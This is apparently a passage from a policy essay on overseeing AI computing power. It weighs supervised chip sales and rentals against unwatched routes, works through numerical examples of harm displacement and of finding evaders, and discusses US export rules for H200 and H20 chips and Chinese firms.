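In the earlier example with 100 units of computing power, closing chip purchases and supervising rentals well brought total harm down to 42.5. If the government also closes rentals, 35 units move to a third route that nobody watches. Closing rentals then reduces total harm only if each unit on the third route does less than 42.5 ÷ 35, or about 1.2, times as much harm as a unit did originally.

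Supervision can also make evaders easier to find. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 customers want to hide what they are doing. If 90 percent of the honest customers choose the supervised route, only 1,045 customers remain outside it, including the 50. An investigator who picks one of those 1,045 at random is almost ten times as likely to find an evader as one who picks from all 10,000.

These benefits depend on the goal. A legal, monitored route is close to essential for seeing large training runs, because developers have little reason to report work they aren't allowed to do. For misuse, identity checks and refusals at a model provider let most people keep using a strong model while the provider watches for attacks. But if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models, monitoring their training achieves very little. A supervised route would have to limit their computing power,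 and a limit low enough to prevent frontier training would send the largest developers to look for another supplier.

The route also has to be attractive enough for people to use. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Many users therefore have no local service that could be supervised. To attract developers, Ball suggests that companies that accept oversight by approved private bodies should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

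Chinese companies may distrust any route that Washington supervises, and Beijing may forbid them to use it. Under the H200 rule, Washington offered better chips in return for information about who used them, but Nvidia had delivered none by the end of May. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to ease when Washington lifted its restriction on the H20, a weaker chip with fewer conditions. A legal route can draw buyers away from smugglers, but the H200's first months suggest that Washington can't create one without some cooperation from Beijing.
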